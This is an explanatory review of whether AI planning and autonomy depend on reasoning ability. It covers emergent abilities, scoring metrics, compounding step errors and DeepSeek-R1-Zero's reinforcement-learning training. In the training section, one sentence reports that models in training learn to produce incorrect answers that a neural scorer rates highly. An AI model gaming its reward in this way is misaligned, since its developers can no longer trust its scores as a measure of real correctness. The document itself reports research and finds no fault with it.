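# Does Long-Horizon Planning and Autonomy in AI Depend on Reasoning Ability?

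## What reasoning, planning, autonomy and a sudden jump mean

Long-horizon planning means deciding which steps to take, and in what order, to reach a goal many steps away. Autonomy means how much of a task a system completes without human direction or correction. Many researchers think both depend on reasoning, which means deriving an answer through intermediate steps, each depending on earlier ones. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and now also write software, search the web and make purchases for their users. If systems can't plan well until they can reason well, a test of reasoning gives early warning of systems that can work alone for long stretches. Otherwise, such a test may give no warning, or a false one.

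### Pretraining, parameters and compute

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual token becomes more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

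$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th token, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that serve as input, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. A model with this training and nothing more is a base model. It continues text fluently, but it is not yet much good at following instructions.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is usually approximated as $C \approx 6ND$, for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, because each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The smallest Llama 3 model in van Duijn and colleagues' comparison has only 8 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens,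 so it took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. It therefore used more than twice the compute of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the parameters. The claim that an ability "appears with scale" is ambiguous unless scale is defined, for example as parameter count or training compute.

Prediction error, which researchers call loss, falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, doubling the number of parameters lowers loss by about 5%. This matters for any claim about sudden abilities because loss is what training directly reduces, and it shows no such sudden change.

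### Chain of thought and reasoning models

After pretraining, developers train the model further. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

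The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then fits the clues to that answer, even though sugar is white and its output includes that fact. A reasoning system tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, finds that the pencil and candle fit badly, and answers "coffee bean". Both systems produce plenty of explanation, but only the reasoning system produces it before the answer, when it can still change the answer.

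A model's written chain of thought is not quite the same as its reasoning, though. Bengio and colleagues note that chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) also surveys work that finds structured representations of arithmetic inside the network. A model may therefore take some intermediate steps without writing them down, so an experimenter who forbids the chain of thought may not remove all of the reasoning.

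### Agents, and one task taken apart

An agent is a model that acts repeatedly, through tools or in some environment, and sees the results. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and calls it again after every action. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) has a more formal version, in which the model's parameters $\theta_t$ and a scaffold $\Sigma_t$, made up of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, jointly determine what the agent does at time $t$. An agent's score on a planning test therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the same model may plan better in a better harness.

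*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the example of an agent that books flights. Suppose a traveller with one suitcase wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Friday.

Planning is choosing steps and their order. A sensible plan is to discard the flights that land too late, look up the baggage fee for the rest, apply any discount, and only then compare prices, because the fee and the discount affect which flight is cheapest.

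Execution means carrying out those steps. The agent has to read each fee off the right line and add it to the right fare. If it takes the fee for hand luggage by mistake, it books the wrong flight even though the plan was good.

Adaptation matters when something does not go as expected. Suppose the airline's site rejects the discount code with no explanation. An agent that only executes its plan would enter the code again, while one that adapts would try the code on another fare, find that it works only for return tickets, and revise the plan.

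Autonomy depends on how often the traveller has to step in, but the word can mean either how independently the agent is allowed to act or how much of the task it gets right without help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the first meaning. At high autonomy the agent decides and executes on its own, and at low autonomy it often pauses for approval. That is largely a setting in the harness. An agent allowed to spend the traveller's money unsupervised is very independent, even if it flies her to the wrong city and so fails the task. The second meaning is the one relevant to reasoning, whatever the agent's permissions.

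In practice, a model can have one of these abilities without another. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm when asked how to solve a problem, but fails to follow it when asked to solve the problem itself, typically losing track of the values of variables. Someone who looked only at the final answer might well conclude that the model could not work out how to solve the problem. Much of the disagreement over whether language models can plan seems to be about failures of this sort.

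Shojaee and colleagues interpreted models' failures on longer puzzles as a limit of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues dispute that interpretation. The models had followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong.

### Three readings of "precondition"

The claim that reasoning is a precondition for planning can mean that reasoning is necessary for planning, that it is sufficient, or only that it helps. Evidence against one of these claims may not be evidence against the others.

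A single model that plans well but reasons badly would refute the claim that planning requires reasoning. The test would have to use unfamiliar tasks, because the web is full of advice on tasks like booking flights, and a model can recite a good plan without working anything out. Good plans from a model that writes no chain of thought would not be enough, since some of the reasoning may happen inside the network.

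If reasoning is sufficient for planning, a model that reasons well enough can plan. A model that solves hard problems in a field such as mathematics but cannot produce a workable plan would refute this, provided that it has the information and tools the plan requires and that the fault lies in the plan. An agent with no access to fares, for example, fails because it lacks information. The knowing-doing gap counts against the idea that reasoning suffices for finishing long tasks, but it provides little evidence about planning, because the algorithm was correct.

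The contributory reading is the weakest claim: better reasoning improves planning, other things being equal. An experimenter could refute it by improving a model's reasoning while holding its pretraining, tools and harness fixed, and finding that its planning does not improve. One such result would refute it only for that task and that range of ability. Support for this reading is also easy to overrate, since larger models and better data may raise reasoning and planning scores together for years even if neither ability improves the other.

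Sinha and colleagues define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. This definition is reasonable, but it makes planning part of reasoning, so no experiment using it could show a model that plans without reasoning. The claim that planning depends on reasoning is worth testing only if researchers measure reasoning on something other than plans, such as arithmetic or proofs, or vary it directly through training.

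### Three kinds of jump

If planning required a minimum level of reasoning, it might appear abruptly as models passed that level. Steady growth would fit better with the view that reasoning helps planning but no minimum is required. Either pattern is only weak evidence, because abrupt changes have several possible causes.

A jump across scale is a sharp rise in measured ability as model size or training compute increases. Wei and colleagues (2022), as quoted by Berti and colleagues, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, with performance near chance up to some threshold. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that other researchers use the word more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained. A model could acquire such an ability gradually, so "emergent" does not by itself mean sudden.

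A jump can also occur during one training run, while the size of the model stays fixed. In the standard example, called grokking, a model learning modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then learns to solve new ones after much more training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related finding by Olsson and colleagues, who studied 34 models and saw an abrupt change at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in every model with more than one layer. The change depended on the number of training tokens, and size hardly mattered beyond the first layer. But if a researcher trained small models on 2 billion tokens and large ones on 10 billion, then compared only the finished models, only the large ones would have gone through the change, and the difference would look like an effect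 of size.

A jump between releases is a sharp rise from one published model to the next, whatever the cause. Most charts of AI progress plot models by release date, so they show this kind of jump. They cannot by themselves establish a jump across scale, because successive models differ in more than size. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Developers also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can greatly improve the small model without making it larger. Outsiders can rarely separate these effects from the effect of scale, because companies disclose little about how they build their leading models.

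Sparse data points can also make smooth progress look like a jump, as when an ability improves steadily in the laboratory for eight months but the company publishes nothing in between. To see a jump across scale, a researcher needs a family of models that share a design and training recipe and differ only in parameters, data and compute, with enough models near the supposed threshold to fill in the curve.

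### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Even a proper family of models can show a steep curve for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the model does each one correctly with probability $p$. Suppose further that the steps are independent, so that success or failure at one does not alter the odds at another, and that nobody repairs an error. Then the probability that all the steps succeed is

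$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps succeed}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this gives $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so a model that has a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

| Step accuracy $p$ | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A rise in accuracy per step from 98% to 99% would look small on a test of single steps, but it nearly triples the success rate at 100 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to dispute the impression that progress is slowing. They also solve the rule for $n$ to find the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate. What counts as one step is partly a matter of choice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, instead measures task length by the time a skilled person would need.

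Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents. Sinha and colleagues find that step accuracy falls as a task goes on, which lowers the success rate below $p^n$. But if the agent or its user catches and fixes a fraction $r$ of the wrong steps before they do harm, the effective step accuracy rises to $p + r(1-p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and half the errors fixed, that is 0.995, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. This figure is the same whether the agent or the user fixes the errors, but the agent is more autonomous if it fixes them itself. A success rate reported without the user's corrections therefore overstates what the agent did on its own.

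The rule also makes it harder to infer better planning from success on longer tasks. If better reasoning makes each step slightly more reliable, the completion rate on long tasks can rise sharply even if the plans do not improve.

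## Multi-step arithmetic and the claim that abilities appear suddenly with scale

Adding 487 and 256 is a multi-step problem. The tens digit depends on the carry from the units, the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the tens, and an error in any column makes the answer wrong. Scores on sums like this did much to start the debate over whether language models acquire multi-step abilities suddenly as they grow.

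### Arithmetic in GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports results for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers used few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before a new question, with no further training. For each type of arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems and counted only exact answers as correct. The two largest models scored as follows.

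| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29% |

To check whether the model had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. They found two of the 2,000 subtraction problems. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

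### How the jump got its name

In 2022, 450 researchers published BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports that scores on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero at first and then rose sharply as size increased. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such cases as examples of emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. They argued that, by this definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

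Arithmetic was their leading example. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. An ability described as "emergent" can still be weak. In OpenAI's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, though Quanta describes it as suddenly able to add. Random guessing almost never produces the correct sum, so a model can score far above chance and still be too inaccurate to use as a calculator.

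Another case was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while much larger ones did substantially better. The larger models included Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion. These two used similar amounts of training compute, so the number of parameters alone can't explain the improvement.

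On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed, so the lack of improvement across GPT-3's sizes did not reflect a permanent limit.

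Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they only start to help at some scale, and they included chain-of-thought prompting. On mathematical word problems, getting LaMDA to write out its steps did not beat asking for the answer directly until training compute reached about $10^{23}$ operations, at 68 billion parameters. But their list also includes an experiment in which researchers trained LaMDA models to write down intermediate results while adding eight-digit numbers. There, the written steps helped from 40 million parameters upwards, a threshold about 1,700 times smaller. The model size at which written steps start to help therefore depends heavily on the task and on whether anyone has trained the model to use them.

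Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. They suggested better training data and design changes as possible reasons. Later models have succeeded at sizes far below the original thresholds. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a base model with no specific training in arithmetic, correctly answered every problem in a set of simple additions and subtractions. Two other base models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, got at least 98.5%. The Llama result is still consistent with a threshold in training compute, because that model used more than twice as much compute as GPT-3.

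### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models had improved gradually, and that the improvement looked sudden because of how researchers scored the models.

Their argument starts from a loss per token, $\ell$, that falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

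$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

A loss of $\ell$ means that the model gives the correct token a probability of $p = e^{-\ell}$. Suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

This is the same rule as for a task of $n$ steps, with tokens in place of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted mistakes using token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the model's answer, which is roughly $L(1-p)$. For a ten-token answer, the two measures give very different results.

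| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Suppose each row is a larger model than the one above it. In a chart of the middle column, the first two models can't do the task, the third occasionally can, and later models improve rapidly. The same answers from the same models show a steady fall in errors when we chart the right-hand column instead.

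Under the formula, halving the loss per token changes the accuracy to its square root. A success rate of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, which still looks like failure on most charts, and further halvings raise it to 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56.

Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. If a model's true success rate is one in a thousand and the test has 100 problems, the model has about a 90% chance of scoring zero. It will then look incapable when it is actually just very unreliable.

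Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the models that had prompted the claim. They asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. When they counted only exact answers as correct, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped at the largest model. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated many more test problems and found that even the small models got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

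The result is good, but it comes from only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a smooth line through the four points cannot rule out an abrupt change between those two sizes.

The choice of metric explains why the curve bends so sharply, but not the underlying improvement, which is large. OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model got under 10% of three-digit additions right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, those figures correspond to less than 46% accuracy per digit for the smaller model and about 93% for the larger one, so accuracy per digit at least doubled with a thirteenfold increase in size.

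More than 92% of the abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had marked as emergent appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which compares the probabilities a model gives to all the options with the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. They also made an image model that got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters appear to acquire the ability suddenly, by requiring several correct classifications in a row.

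Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching may disguise small improvements that compound. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved with model size even while scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps seem to be products of the analysis, not that real jumps are impossible.

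### Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

If scoring were the whole explanation, a continuous measure should always give a smooth curve. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, using models they had trained themselves. The models shared the same collection of English and Chinese text, the same way of splitting it into tokens and the same design. The researchers trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested saved copies at regular intervals. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. They plotted scores on twelve tasks against pretraining loss instead of model size.

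Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four tasks were a Chinese exam, MMLU, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems that take several steps. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

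All twelve tasks used all-or-nothing scoring, so such scoring does not by itself produce a jump. Trivia answers are short, though, which leaves little room for errors to compound. Du and colleagues also rescored the two exams using the probability the model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the bend at 2.2 remained.

The result for the Brier score was less clear, because the score also improved somewhat before the threshold. Du and colleagues point out that such an improvement need not mean that the model is getting better at the task. The score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence on a random option has an expected score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is less confident but no better at identifying the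 correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on this score for the LaMDA tasks, so part of the smooth improvement they found there could come from reduced confidence.

Edit distance has a similar weakness. It counts missing and surplus digits as errors, so a model that learns only how long the answer should be will score better without getting better at addition. A smooth curve is useful evidence about addition only if the score tracks skill at addition. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that a measure should be judged by how well it reflects mastery of the task, as well as by its mathematical form.

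Du and colleagues found a threshold followed by gradual improvement rather than a leap to competence. They used continuous scoring only for the two multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K, the task closest to multi-step reasoning, they reported only whether the final answer matched, so the choice of metric could still explain some of the bend in its curve. The loss figure of 2.2 is specific to their training text and tokenization, and a model trained on different data could have the same loss but quite different abilities.

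### One training run per size

Charts of emergence usually show one model at each size, because training a large model many times would be too expensive. They therefore miss how results can vary with the random seed, a number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) examines this variation in small models trained from scratch on addition, with 200 seeds for every size.

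The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on numbers of 40 digits. They wrote their answers backwards, starting with the units, and had markers to help them line up the digits. At many sizes, most models fell into one of two groups, although they had the same design and training data. Some had learned a procedure that carried over to longer numbers, and others had not.

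As the models grew, the share that succeeded (scoring above 20%) rose gradually, apart from one sudden step discussed below, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by two successes, and the laboratory will then report that the ability appears at the third size. Another laboratory using different seeds might well report that it appears at the second or fourth.

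Under this account, unlike the metric argument, a given model either really has learned the procedure or has not. Zhao and colleagues checked this by replacing exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two groups were still visible.

Repeating the pretraining of a full language model was too expensive, so the researchers reset the final layers of two Qwen2.5 base models to random values and trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU, the scores of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%. The larger model (1.5 billion) consistently scored around 25% or better. The smaller model's losses also split into two groups, and a statistical test showed that this split was very unlikely to be due to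 chance.

The MMLU result is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score 25%. Unlike the successful models, the failing ones mostly did not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the ability that appeared suddenly was largely the ability to use the format. This might also explain some of the MMLU jump in larger models, though Du and colleagues found no such jump on a reading test with much the same format and attributed the difference to difficulty.

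The addition experiment is better evidence of a real minimum. One-layer models of every width tested were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but none learned to add longer ones. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Wei and colleagues had suggested that a task with $l$ sequential steps may need a network with at least on the order of $l$ layers, which is a reason to expect such a minimum. Writing the steps out loosens this limit, since the network runs again for every token it writes. But three layers is tiny compared with any commercial model, and most runs at that depth still failed. The smallest model that can learn a procedure may be far smaller than the one in which researchers first notice it.

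Very small models also change abruptly during training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked the length of its words, how many were correct or incorrect, and how varied its vocabulary was. Early in training, these measures shifted together as the model began to write real words instead of fragments, while the standard loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong call this a phase transition, by analogy with the abrupt change in density when water turns to vapour.

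The finding comes from a single model of fixed size, so it concerns a jump during training and has no direct bearing on jumps across scale. Hong and Hong also believe that their measures avoid the metric problem because they have no arbitrary cut-off. But the lack of a cut-off does not seem to be enough, since a five-letter word is correct only if all five letters are. By the earlier formula, raising accuracy per letter from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the share of correct five-letter words from 8% to 59%.

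### Forecasting an ability that arrives sharply

In their 2026 textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues still treat the claim that abilities emerge suddenly as contested, and they print it alongside the redrawn charts, which show smooth curves.

Much of the dispute doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer. In an example from Quanta Magazine, 376 is a much more accurate answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34, and a measure of a model's progress should reflect that. But an invoice for 376 is still wrong. The magazine reports Wei's reply that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. With 70% accuracy per token, a ten-token answer is wrong 97 times in 100, which is too often to be useful. At 95% it is right 60% of the time, which is useful if the user can check it. A steady rise in accuracy per token can therefore make a model usable quickly.

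A forecaster should therefore track accuracy per token and calculate the rate of perfect answers from it. Per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.7 give reason to expect 0.8 or 0.9 from larger models, while the corresponding rates of perfect answers, 0.001 and 0.03, may suggest that the task is out of reach. The formula also helps with longer problems, because an answer twice as long needs half the loss per token for the same success rate.

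This only works if the forecaster knows what to count. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when. Correct digits are easy to count, but it is much less clear what would earn partial credit in a travel plan or a research project.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to forecast without a smooth measure. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of one task. They fine-tuned saved copies of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and found that the scores still stayed flat and then rose, but that the rise began in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved it earlier still. They described each curve as

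$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B$$

where $\ell$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the score before the rise, $A$ is its slope, and $E$ is the loss at which it begins. They then fitted the way $E$ moves with the number of fine-tuning examples $m$:

$$E(m) = k(\log m)^{a} + b$$

The constants $k$, $a$ and $b$ come from the data. Setting $m$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts where the rise will begin without fine-tuning.

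On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. That fourfold gap is useful but modest, since the step from GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model to its 175-billion-parameter model was about thirteenfold. Other models had also already made the jumps being predicted. Still, the result suggests that scores can stay flat even when models have an ability that a few hundred examples would bring out.

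Planning tests often give credit only if every action in the plan is valid, so the same effect can occur in their scores. Steadily improving accuracy per action could produce a sudden rise in planning scores, so such a rise would not show that reasoning had crossed some minimum level. Better evidence for a minimum would be a jump in accuracy per action itself, across many training runs of models that differ only in size. Gains from reinforcement learning and the rise in planning scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 are not evidence of this kind, since more than size changed.

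## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning learned by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's reasoning scores without changing its size or pretraining. Comparing the same model before and after this training isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a small model with a large one.

OpenAI launched o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, o1 got 74.4% of the problems right, while OpenAI's ordinary chat model GPT-4o got 9.3%. OpenAI did not disclose its method, and ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of abstract reasoning, complained that outsiders could only speculate about o1 and its successor o3.

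In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that gave similar scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. For R1, the version meant for the public, the company added several rounds of training on selected examples. R1-Zero is more useful here because its training was simpler.

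### How the training works

The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each training step began with a batch of questions whose answers a program could check. The prompt required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate marked sections, but did not specify how to reason.

The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each question, which differed because it picks tokens partly at random. A program then rewarded each answer for being correct and for using the right format. To check correctness, it compared the final result with the known one for mathematics and ran tests for code. The researchers avoided scoring answers with another neural network, since a model in training tends to find incorrect answers that such a network scores highly.

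The next step turned rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than the rest of its group. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ in a group of $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model writes four answers.

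| Answer | How the model got there | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | Correct | 1 | +1.73 |
| 52 | Counted multiples of 15 twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 47 | Included 100 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 40 | Left out multiples of 15 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the first answer becomes more probable and the other three less so. More exactly, it maximises

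$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

averaged over questions. Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing that ratio far beyond $1 \pm \varepsilon$ in a single update, and the term $\beta D_{KL}$ penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

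An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. This prediction is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it needs no second network.

The reward applies to the whole answer. In the example, 47 came from the right method with one slip, but it gets the same penalty as 52. The reward doesn't indicate which step was wrong, so the model has to learn this over many questions.

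If all the answers in a group are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%. So training can only start with problems that the base model already solves sometimes, although what the model learns from them may later help with harder ones.

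### The training curve

R1-Zero's AIME score began at 15.6%. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it rose steadily to 71.0%. The current version gives a final score of 77.9%, the figure Nature Asia reported when *Nature* published the work in September 2025. The two versions also give different scores (73.3% and 75.8%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the same scores on the MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench tests.

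The current version also reports a jump at training step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer. An answer that hits the limit before reaching a result earns no reward, so some of the jump may come from answers that were already on course to be correct and now had room to finish. We therefore don't need to suppose that the model suddenly acquired a new ability.

Guo and colleagues also tracked the model's accuracy on the MATH test, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and there the improvement looks gradual. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95%, and on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

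The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. They also contained more signs of self-checking. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote of an "aha moment" and started again from the first step. The researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training as at the start.

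That count is weaker evidence than it looks. The list includes "but" and "however", and the answers had become several times longer, so the count could rise even if the model checked itself no more often per page. The word "wait" followed a more distinctive pattern: it was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But the length limit doubled around then, so this timing, too, may reflect the settings more than the model.

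The model might also have picked up this style in pretraining. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that came out before o1. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 7.9%. Long chains of thought from earlier reasoning models therefore do not seem necessary for the method to work.

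Model size also matters. In early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The minimum size probably depends on what the model learned in pretraining, because the method also worked with Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics and is as small as the smallest model that failed.

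### Creating an ability or making it reliable

The base model scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning. Did the training teach it to solve new problems, or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally?

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

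$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a made-up test with two problems, the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

On one attempt, training has roughly tripled the score. On 256 attempts, the trained model does much worse than the base model.

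Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Both versions took six tests with the same prompts and no worked examples. The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Programming and picture-based mathematics gave similar results.

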